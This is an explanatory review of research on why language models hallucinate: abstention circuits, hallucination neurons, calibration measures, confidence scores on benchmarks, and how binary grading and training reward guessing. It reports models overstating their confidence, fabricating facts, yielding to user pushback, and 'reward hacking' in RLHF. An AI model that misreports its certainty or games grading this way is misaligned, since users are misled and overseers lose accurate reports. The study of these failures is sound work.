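The abstaining tokens were 17 typical openings, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and every other token counted as answering. If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

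Each component adds its output to the same list of numbers, so Δ is approximately a sum of the components' contributions. To find the important ones, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each candidate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They trained the gates twice, once with pressure to open and once with pressure to close. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates resisted the pressure, typically about 5% of the model. In all ten models, more components were labeled as promoting answers than abstention over the first 80% of the layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a tendency to answer builds up early and that the signal to abstain often comes too late to reverse it.

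The labels are less clear than this account suggests. Removing the abstention components switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% from answering to abstaining, but two models, Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini, accounted for more than half of the switches to answering. In four of the ten models, removing the components increased abstention. One reason is that the label depends on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component can push the model toward answering in both cases and still receive the abstention label.

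Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of the abstention components. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model answered anyway.

| Model | Normal strength | 3 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0 | 14.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7 | 22.8 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 |
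| Ministral 14B | 38.0 | 24.5 | 38.0 |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1 | 14.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5 | 10.8 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3 | 40.9 | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9 | 25.6 | 10.8 |
| Average | 29.6 | 19.7 | 26.3 |

When the abstention components were amplified to three times their normal strength, the rate fell by about 60% in Qwen 3.5 4B and Phi-4 mini but by less than 10% in the two Gemma models. Before amplification, the Gemma models' average margin on the questions they wrongly answered was at least three times that of any other model, so the abstention components had a much larger margin to offset.

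The improvement came with more wrong abstentions on answerable questions, which rose on average from 32.0% to 41.5%. Amplification mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other, since the share of correct decisions hardly changed (69.2% to 69.4%) with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

At 1,000 times normal strength, eight models returned to roughly their original rates, while the two Gemma models improved further. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the nearly identical rates at 100 and 1,000 times to a step that rescales the list of numbers to a standard size before the next component uses it. Once the amplified output is much larger than everything else in the list, amplifying it further has almost no effect after rescaling.

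This doesn't explain why the rates level off so close to their starting points. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the abstention components are too weak to guarantee abstention, because extreme amplification of the answering components removed nearly all wrong abstentions in most models. The scoring may also have contributed to this difference. Extreme amplification obscures most information about the question, which could make the first token close to arbitrary. Since all but 17 tokens count as answering, an arbitrary token would almost always count as an answer.

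A small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's components to decide when to abstain worked better than amplifying the circuit. It made the correct decision 81.4% of the time, and wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. So the components contain useful information that the model's output does not fully reflect.

### Neurons associated with hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They selected 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it answered incorrectly in all ten. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the key words of the answer. Then they trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons as possible.

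The classifier needed fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in each of six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was right about 82.7% of trivia answers, compared with 68.4% for one using the same number of random neurons. The score from random neurons suggests that much of the information is spread across the network. On questions about invented things, the classifier's accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

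Multiplying the selected neurons' activity by up to three generally made models more compliant. They more often accepted false premises, such as cats having feathers, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, with fabrication as one result. The effect was irregular in some models. They also accept that suppressing the neurons is not enough on its own to control hallucination.

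These neurons seem to arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the six assistants also predicted errors better than chance in the corresponding base models, and in most cases post-training had changed the selected neurons less than others. The features also seem to arise in pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues found theirs with autoencoders trained on the base model, and instruction tuning barely changed the angle that Galeone and colleagues measured.

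But a signal that arises in pretraining does not determine how the model uses it. Google included examples of declining to answer in Gemma 2's post-training, and Claude 3.5 Haiku made up a sport for Batkin when completing plain text but declined to answer when responding as an assistant. Post-training probably teaches models to use existing signals to decide when to abstain, though they don't do so reliably.

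Later work supports the detection result more than the idea of special neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two 4-billion-parameter models. Two to nine neurons were enough to predict errors, with AUROCs from 0.612 to 0.974 depending on the model and question set. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B had activity closely correlated with that of other neurons. The method had picked a few representatives from larger groups, and different samples of the training data produced noticeably different selections.

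Switching off the selected neurons did not improve the answers. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the small drop was not specific to the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues counted abstentions as wrong, so some of the drop could come from the model abstaining more often. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect that removing these neurons would remove hallucinations and leave correct answers intact.

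The neurons also differ between tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on six subjects in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but only 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a different one. Detecting vulnerabilities in code was the hardest task, averaging 0.585 even within the subject. Some of the tasks ask for a moral judgement or the sentiment of a financial phrase, and mistakes on these are quite different from making up a fact such as a birthday. That may be why the results look worse than those of Gao and colleagues, whose classifiers carried over fairly well from trivia to biomedical questions.

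### From small models to frontier models

Detection seems to carry over to larger models better than steering does. Nguyen and colleagues found that Δ generally separated answerable from unanswerable questions better in the larger model of each family. Their classifier also improved decisions in models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.3 percentage points on two new sets of questions. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering had weaker effects in the larger of two Gemma 2 models, and Gao and colleagues saw smaller changes in compliance in their three largest models than in their three smallest.

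These experiments don't establish how the frontier models of late 2026 work. Outsiders cannot run these tests on models whose weights are private, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the one commercial model examined here, is several generations old. Most of the experiments also covered activity just before an answer or during a short one. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first and recall a missing fact along the way, so an early signal to abstain could be out of date by the time the model answers.

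## Does a model know how likely it is to be right?

Reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights. Most users have only the text, which sometimes includes a figure such as "90% sure". Researchers need many questions with known answers to check that figure, because one right or wrong answer can't show whether 90% was a good estimate. Models have useful information about their own accuracy, but the confidence they state is usually too high, and the training that turns a base model into an assistant often makes its probabilities less reliable.

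### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with these results:

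| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20 | 40% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 50–80% | 30 | 70% | 18 | 60% | 10 |
| Above 80% | 50 | 95% | 35 | 70% | 25 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5 percentage points. Average confidence over all 100 answers is 76.5%, and 63 are right, a difference of 13.5 points. The ECE is larger because underconfidence in the lowest bin does not cancel overconfidence in the others. Some tests use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. The result here is 19.0 points, because squaring gives more weight to the large gap.

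A low ECE doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This model is right 63% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it stated 63% confidence in every answer. The Brier score does reflect how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 63% every time scores 0.233, while stating 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one scores a perfect 0. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that a model can improve its Brier score through either better calibration or better separation, so they also report AUROC, which measures separation alone.

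### Four ways to measure confidence

The model in the earlier example gives 1931 a probability of 0.6 as the year a bridge opened. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such token probabilities as the most direct signal of confidence. The model already computes them to generate text, but many commercial services don't show them. They also depend on wording. Even when nearly all of a model's probability goes to answers that give the same year, it may be divided among "1931", "It opened in 1931" and "The year was 1931", so that no single answer looks likely.

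A user can ask a model to state its confidence as a number in any chat window. But the model generates that number as text, so a model that assigns 1931 a probability of 0.6 may not write "60%". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2023 research which found that instruction-tuned models' stated numbers were better calibrated than their token probabilities. Terven and colleagues cite a study which found that stated confidence was often too high and that different prompts gave uneven improvements. Both findings can be true, because post-training can leave token probabilities even less well calibrated than the stated numbers.

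A third method asks the model to judge an answer after producing it. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* and called the result P(True). The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, and the model's scores for "True" and "False" as the next token give

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = score(True) − score(False)

If z is 2, P(True) is 88%. Suppose only 60% of answers with z = 2 are right on a set of questions with known answers. Developers can then replace z with αz + β, choosing α and β so that P(True) matches the observed accuracy. With α = 0.5 and β = −0.6, P(True) for the same answer falls to 60%.

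Terven and colleagues made this correction for Qwen3-14B, an open model, and showed an answer only if its corrected P(True) exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. Averaged over the two thresholds, 20.2% of answers to a set of trivia questions passed, and 23.0% of those were wrong. They then trained a copy of the model on 8,000 of its own answers, labeled right or wrong, and used it as a separate judge. With this judge, 30.9% of answers passed, and 14.5% of those were wrong. On NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, the trained judge still scored worse than abstaining every time. The correction also came from the trivia questions alone, so a judge that works on one kind of question may need new labeled examples for another.

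The last method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. If six of ten sampled answers are 1931, the agreement is 60%. This needs no access to token probabilities, but it multiplies the computation required. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* that resampling on difficult reasoning tests takes about 100 times the computation of a normal run.

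### Semantic entropy

Counting identical answers fails when a model words the same answer differently each time. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, counts meanings instead. It works in four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with enough randomness for them to differ.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A language model can make this judgement.
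3. Estimate the probability p of each group, for example as its share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question about where a composer was born. Five mean Lyon, three mean Dijon and two mean Nantes. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03

If ten differently worded answers all meant Lyon, the entropy over their meanings would be 0, and if each named a different city, it would be ln 10, or about 2.30. Entropy calculated over the exact wordings would be 2.30 in every case. Developers can pick a cutoff for the entropy over meanings using questions with known answers, then flag anything above it as a likely invention.

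The grouping step can go wrong. Li and Du (2026) note in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that the usual procedure assigns answers to groups one by one, so the result can depend on the order of the samples. Real answers also overlap, as "Lyon", "near Lyon" and "the Lyon area" do, so they don't divide cleanly into groups. Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups and report more stable estimates, especially with few samples.

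The method's main limitation is that it measures agreement rather than truth, which better grouping cannot fix. If the composer was born in Dijon and all ten answers mean Lyon, the semantic entropy is 0 and the method misses the error. It often misses copied myths and outdated answers, such as the old Vietnamese provinces, for the same reason. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary inventions, so these errors are outside its purpose. The method also raises false alarms on questions with many right answers, such as a request to name any French city.

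Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not remove the blind spot. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The predictions tracked true accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option, which is close to what repeated sampling measures. The models learned to track consistency early in training, and that ability carried over to new datasets. The ability to track accuracy developed later and did not carry over. A high prediction on an unfamiliar subject may therefore mean only that the model would give the same answer again.

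### Base models and assistants

Early studies found that base models were fairly well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. According to later papers, Kadavath and colleagues reported both results in 2022. The charts described earlier, from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, showed the same change after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites GPT-4 as evidence that post-training can damage calibration while improving accuracy.

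*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this beyond multiple choice by measuring calibration over the meanings of open models' free-text answers. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a few words or a full sentence. Size hardly mattered, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Among the post-trained models, one tuned only on worked examples stayed better calibrated than one also tuned with direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference tuning.

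The explanation is that the stages of training penalise different things. When a model learns to predict text, from web pages or worked examples, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. This penalty is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true ones. If a statement is true 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.61 at a probability of 0.7 but 0.93 at 0.95. (The same property keeps δ small in pretraining.) Preference tuning rewards a bigger difference between the preferred response and its rival, and its penalty is not minimised at the true frequency.

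A reward for correct answers can hurt calibration even more. Suppose a base model faces many questions like the one about the bridge, and its top three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that are accurate on average. Sampling from them gives the right answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. Always giving the top answer raises that to 60%, so the reward pushes the top answer's probability towards 1. The model then assigns nearly 100% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time, and repeated sampling almost always gives the same answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and that adding a reward for accurate confidence improves it.

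Reinforcement learning is not the only cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 analysis that attributes the problem mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data. This is hard to reconcile with the better result for worked examples, unless the outcome depends on which examples are used. A model with little knowledge of a subject would learn to copy the confidence if it were trained on another model's confident answers about that subject.

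Post-training also makes confidence depend on details that should be irrelevant. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. Wording affected the chat version's answers more, and averaging over paraphrases barely improved the base version's calibration because it was already well calibrated on each one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a 2026 study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which instruction-tuned models were more confident in an answer that appeared as their own output than in the same answer from a user. This is a problem for methods such as P(True) if the model judges its answer in the same conversation.

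The contrast between base models and assistants is less clear when models reason step by step. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned this way. For example, when a model's most common answer appears in 60% of samples, it might be right 90% of the time. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on one set of mathematics problems and overconfident on another.

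### Confidence figures from recent models

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of subjects, and models must state their confidence in every answer. At first publication, the models tested got under 10% of questions right and had root-mean-square calibration errors above 80 points. By August 2025, the best accuracy in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* table was 25.3%, and calibration errors ranged from 34 to 89 points. On Scale Labs' late-2026 *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, the top entry has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points, and the second has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points.

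Much of this improvement would have happened even if the models' stated confidence had never changed. A model that states 93% confidence for every answer has a calibration error of 85 points when 8% of its answers are right and 38 points when 55% are. An overconfident model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. This estimate is within 3 points of the average confidence that Han and colleagues published for four OpenAI models. The table below uses their measurements for o1 and o3 and the estimate for the newer models, whose May 2026 scores appear in the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

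| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 93% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | about 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | about 83% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | about 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | about 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | about 97% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right almost six times as often as o1, but its average confidence was at least as high as o1's. The late-2026 entry with a calibration error of 20 looks like a real change, because its accuracy is nearly the same as Gemini's and its average confidence must be around 66%.

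A model's calibration error can fall a lot without the model getting better at picking out its correct answers, as happened with o3. Han and colleagues replaced each model's confidence figures with random numbers from 0 to 100. This gave o3 an error of 36, close to the 34 it got with its own figures. For the other three models, their own figures gave much larger errors than the random numbers did. Although o3 had stopped stating 90% for everything and spread its confidence figures almost evenly over the whole range, its accuracy did not visibly rise from the low-confidence bins to the high ones.

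On GSM8K, a set of easy mathematics problems, o3 was underconfident. It got 96.7% right with an average confidence of 84%. When Han and colleagues also asked o3 to explain its confidence figure, the average rose to 90% and the calibration error fell from 24 to 9, although o3 never gave the explanation. Because the figure changes this much with the prompt, it is a weak guide to whether any single answer is right. It still contains some information, since o3's average confidence was 29 points lower on the harder test.

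Other tests have had similar results. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (2026), ChatGPT-5 had the highest accuracy, but the correlation between its stated confidence and its accuracy was slightly negative and not statistically significant, as was Gemini 2.5's. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, people and ChatGPT predicted their scores before answering a set of questions and estimated them again afterwards. On average, people predicted 18.0 right answers, got 15.5 and afterwards estimated 16.7. ChatGPT predicted 22.7, got 16.3 and afterwards estimated 22.9, so answering the questions did not reduce its overconfidence.

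Kalai and colleagues inferred models' confidence from whether they chose to answer, instead of asking them for a number. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that abstaining on a factual question would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer, so a guess was worthwhile only if it was more than 75% likely to be right. All four scored less than they would have by always abstaining, which means that under 75% of the answers they chose to give were right. They also scored less than they would have by always abstaining when it earned 90% of the credit.

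With some exceptions, open base models are still well calibrated on short answers, and preference tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning still tend to undo this. It is harder to tell whether the same happens in the newest commercial models, because outsiders can rarely test the base versions. The commercial assistants are still mostly overconfident on difficult questions, though a few are now much less so than the rest.

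### Calibrated and still fabricating

A perfectly calibrated model can still invent facts. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or about 0.3%. Whichever date it outputs will be right about 0.3% of the time, matching its probability, so its calibration error is zero. But the model still has to output something, and if "I don't know" has little probability, it outputs a date, which is wrong about 99.7% of the time.

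Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet it has the maximum calibration error of 100%.

A rule that turns low confidence into abstention, such as "answer only above 75%", prevents the false birthday. Calibration makes the rule work as intended, and separation determines how many correct answers the model still gives. A model that follows the rule moves probability from dates to "I don't know", so its output no longer matches the text it learned from. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in their theorem's sense, which compares the model's output with that text. The confidence figures it gives for its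 answers can still be accurate.

### Certain wording and its readers

"He was born on 7 March" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 99% or 0.3%. A model produces words such as "probably", like any other tokens, where they are likely to come next. Biographies rarely hedge a birthday, because the writer has usually looked it up. A model that learns to imitate biographies states birthdays with the same certainty, but without looking them up.

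Precise answers sound more certain. OpenAI's preprint contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The open model gave three exact dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, all of them wrong. His birthday is in autumn, so the vaguer answer would have been correct.

A model's network often contains the information needed to word its answers more cautiously. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence mainly improved how its later layers converted an existing signal into a number. After training, the model stated low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

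There is less evidence on how wording affects readers. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people worked with answers from a language model. People caught 16.2% of the model's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only its estimated probability of being right. In the researchers' revised analysis, however, the variation across all four kinds of support tested narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They withdrew their original emphasis on persuasion and concluded that no single kind of support works best for every task. Explanations reliably raised people's confidence but did not reliably improve their accuracy.

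Another experiment suggests that people may be less likely to say "I don't know" when a model gives them an answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to AI advice cut "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If both are shares of all responses, wrong answers rose from 29% to 88%. These figures don't separate the effect of confident wording from the effect of having an answer to copy.

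Adding a confidence figure to every answer may help only some readers. Kalai and colleagues think that in many applications, withholding an answer that is probably wrong is better than showing it with a warning, especially for users who ignore such warnings.

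## Why does guessing survive the later stages of training?

Post-training teaches models to withhold some answers that are probably wrong, but many assistants still answer questions they have little chance of getting right. One possible reason is that developers decide which models and methods to keep using tests on which a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Another is that some training steps demonstrate or reward guessing directly, which changes the model's weights. The evidence for these two explanations is quite different.

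### The best response under binary grading

Binary grading gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. The grader must accept at least one plausible answer, so the plausible answers' probabilities of being right add up to at least 1. Because the list of plausible answers is finite, at least one of them has a probability above zero. Giving that answer earns more on average than the 0 points for abstaining.

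When a model has no information about a person's birthday, a guess therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If graders deducted a point for each error, a guess would average 1/365 − 364/365, or about −0.99, and abstaining would be better.

The proof applies to any model, including one with a search tool. OpenAI's preprint points out that when a search finds nothing useful, binary grading still favours a guess. Imperfect graders can raise the average score for guessing. Many tests use a language model as the judge, and these judges sometimes accept long wrong answers. If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers, a birthday guess would score about 0.053 points on average, roughly 19 times as much as with a perfect judge.

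The proof doesn't cover questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. It also describes the response that scores best, but a model will learn to give that response only if some part of its development favors higher scores.

### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues reviewed four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard each combine several existing tests, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on their own test. Together, the four use ten benchmarks.

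| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice or exact match | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR, BBH | None |
| Comparison with a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | None |
| Multiple choice or comparison with a reference answer | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Tests run on the model's code | SWE-bench | None |
| Checks that the text follows instructions | IFEval | None |
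| A language model's rating from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Some |

WildBench was the only benchmark reviewed that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even its scale may favour a false answer over "I don't know". An "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, the score for a response that does not help the user solve the problem. A "fair" response gets 5 or 6 even if it contains factual errors or hallucinations.

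The review covers only the best-known leaderboards, and one of them, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. The wider HELM collection has hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. But developers advertise their results on the ten benchmarks. Google's description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

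Adding one more test for hallucination may not change much, because abstaining more often lowers a model's score on nearly every major benchmark. OpenAI's preprint contrasts this with a chatbot that starts too many responses with "Certainly". A single test for that habit is enough, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score.

### o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, to show how much the choice of score matters. They gave both models the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers earned credit. The last column of the table shows the scores with one point deducted for each error.

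| Model and instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Unanswered (%) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a point per error puts GPT-5-mini far ahead. (A model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both.)

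When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate (21.8% versus 20.2%), so its lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining, not from knowing less. Most of its abstentions were sensible. Without the instruction to guess, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. The instruction made it answer another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

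A developer who looked only at accuracy measured without the instruction would choose o4-mini. This choice is the simplest example of the selection pressure. It doesn't explain how o4-mini came to answer almost everything, which depends on its training.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Some worked examples in supervised fine-tuning contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Researchers had suggested that such examples teach a model to state things it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

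They first had to find out which facts their model, the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, could already recall. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. This was the case for 36% of the questions. When asked where a place called Benedict is, for instance, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. A fact was "highly known" if the model's most probable answer was right with every prompt.

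They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on other questions. The results fitted a simple formula fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that made up a tenth of the training set lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points, while learning the same number of known facts raised it by about 0.7.

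The damage came late in training, because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the training set was split evenly between the two, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, to 38.8% after 50 passes. Training only on unknown facts did much more damage, reducing accuracy on test questions about highly known facts from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

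Developers can avoid much of this by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also kept the unknown questions but changed their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, while right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%.

Accuracy also fell, though less, on seven types of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis. But they tested only one model, and later work favours a different explanation.

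*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three open models. Accuracy on facts that the model already knew and that were not in the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy did not fall.

To find the cause, they taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, a mixture of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points when the names looked real and by at most 4 when they were random. With 10,000, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic. If the model were simply learning to answer without knowledge,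 both kinds of name should have caused similar losses, since it knew nothing about either kind of place.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, a model becomes more likely to place Milan there too. This is strong evidence about why models forget, but weaker evidence against a habit of guessing. The experiment counted only questions that the model could originally answer, so it would not detect whether the model also started guessing more often about things it never knew.

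The effect is probably smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a common set of instructions and responses, its accuracy on known facts peaked and then fell 7.4 points, ending 2.6 points below the base model's. The fall was 1.7 points when they kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version. Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data can cause errors, but developers have several ways to limit these errors without changing benchmarks.

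### Preference tuning

Human raters may prefer a confident, detailed answer to an honest "I don't know", especially if they can't check the details. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called a reward model learns to predict which of two responses raters will prefer. Training then makes responses with high predicted scores more likely. A common formula for the prediction is

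P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the score of A minus the score of B. Suppose raters choose an exact birthday over "I don't know" in 70% of pairs because they have no way to check it. The reward model learns a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the birthday, whether or not the date is right.

How often this happens in practice is uncertain, and preference tuning also reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) suggests that preference data may contain too few refusals or may not reward them, but it does not test this. Mohsin and colleagues link binary grading to "reward hacking" in RLHF, where a model learns to score well without doing the task well, but they cite no measurement of it.

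*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence by comparing training methods on four sets of factual questions. Without search results in the prompt, the RLHF version of Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 57.8% of questions on average, up from 53.1% for the original. But it also abstained more often, on 21.5% of questions instead of 14.8%, and its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. That looks more like a loss of knowledge or recall than a greater tendency to answer confidently. With search results, RLHF reduced wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6%. In the other model tested, Qwen2.5 7B, RLHF changed the rate of wrong answers by only about one percentage point, with or without search results.

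The idea that raters teach models to bluff is therefore plausible, but these results don't confirm it. A better test would compare preference data from raters who could check the facts with data from raters who could not.

### Rewards for right answers

The evidence is much stronger for reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. Developers use it widely for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and this training can also improve recall of stored facts. It usually applies binary grading, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

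A popular method called GRPO has the model produce several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. Responses above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and a group of eight contains one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions. The average reward is 1/8, so the right answer gets +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. These add up to +0.5 for the four attempts to answer and −0.5 for the four abstentions. If no attempt is right, every reward equals the average and nothing changes. With this reward, training can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

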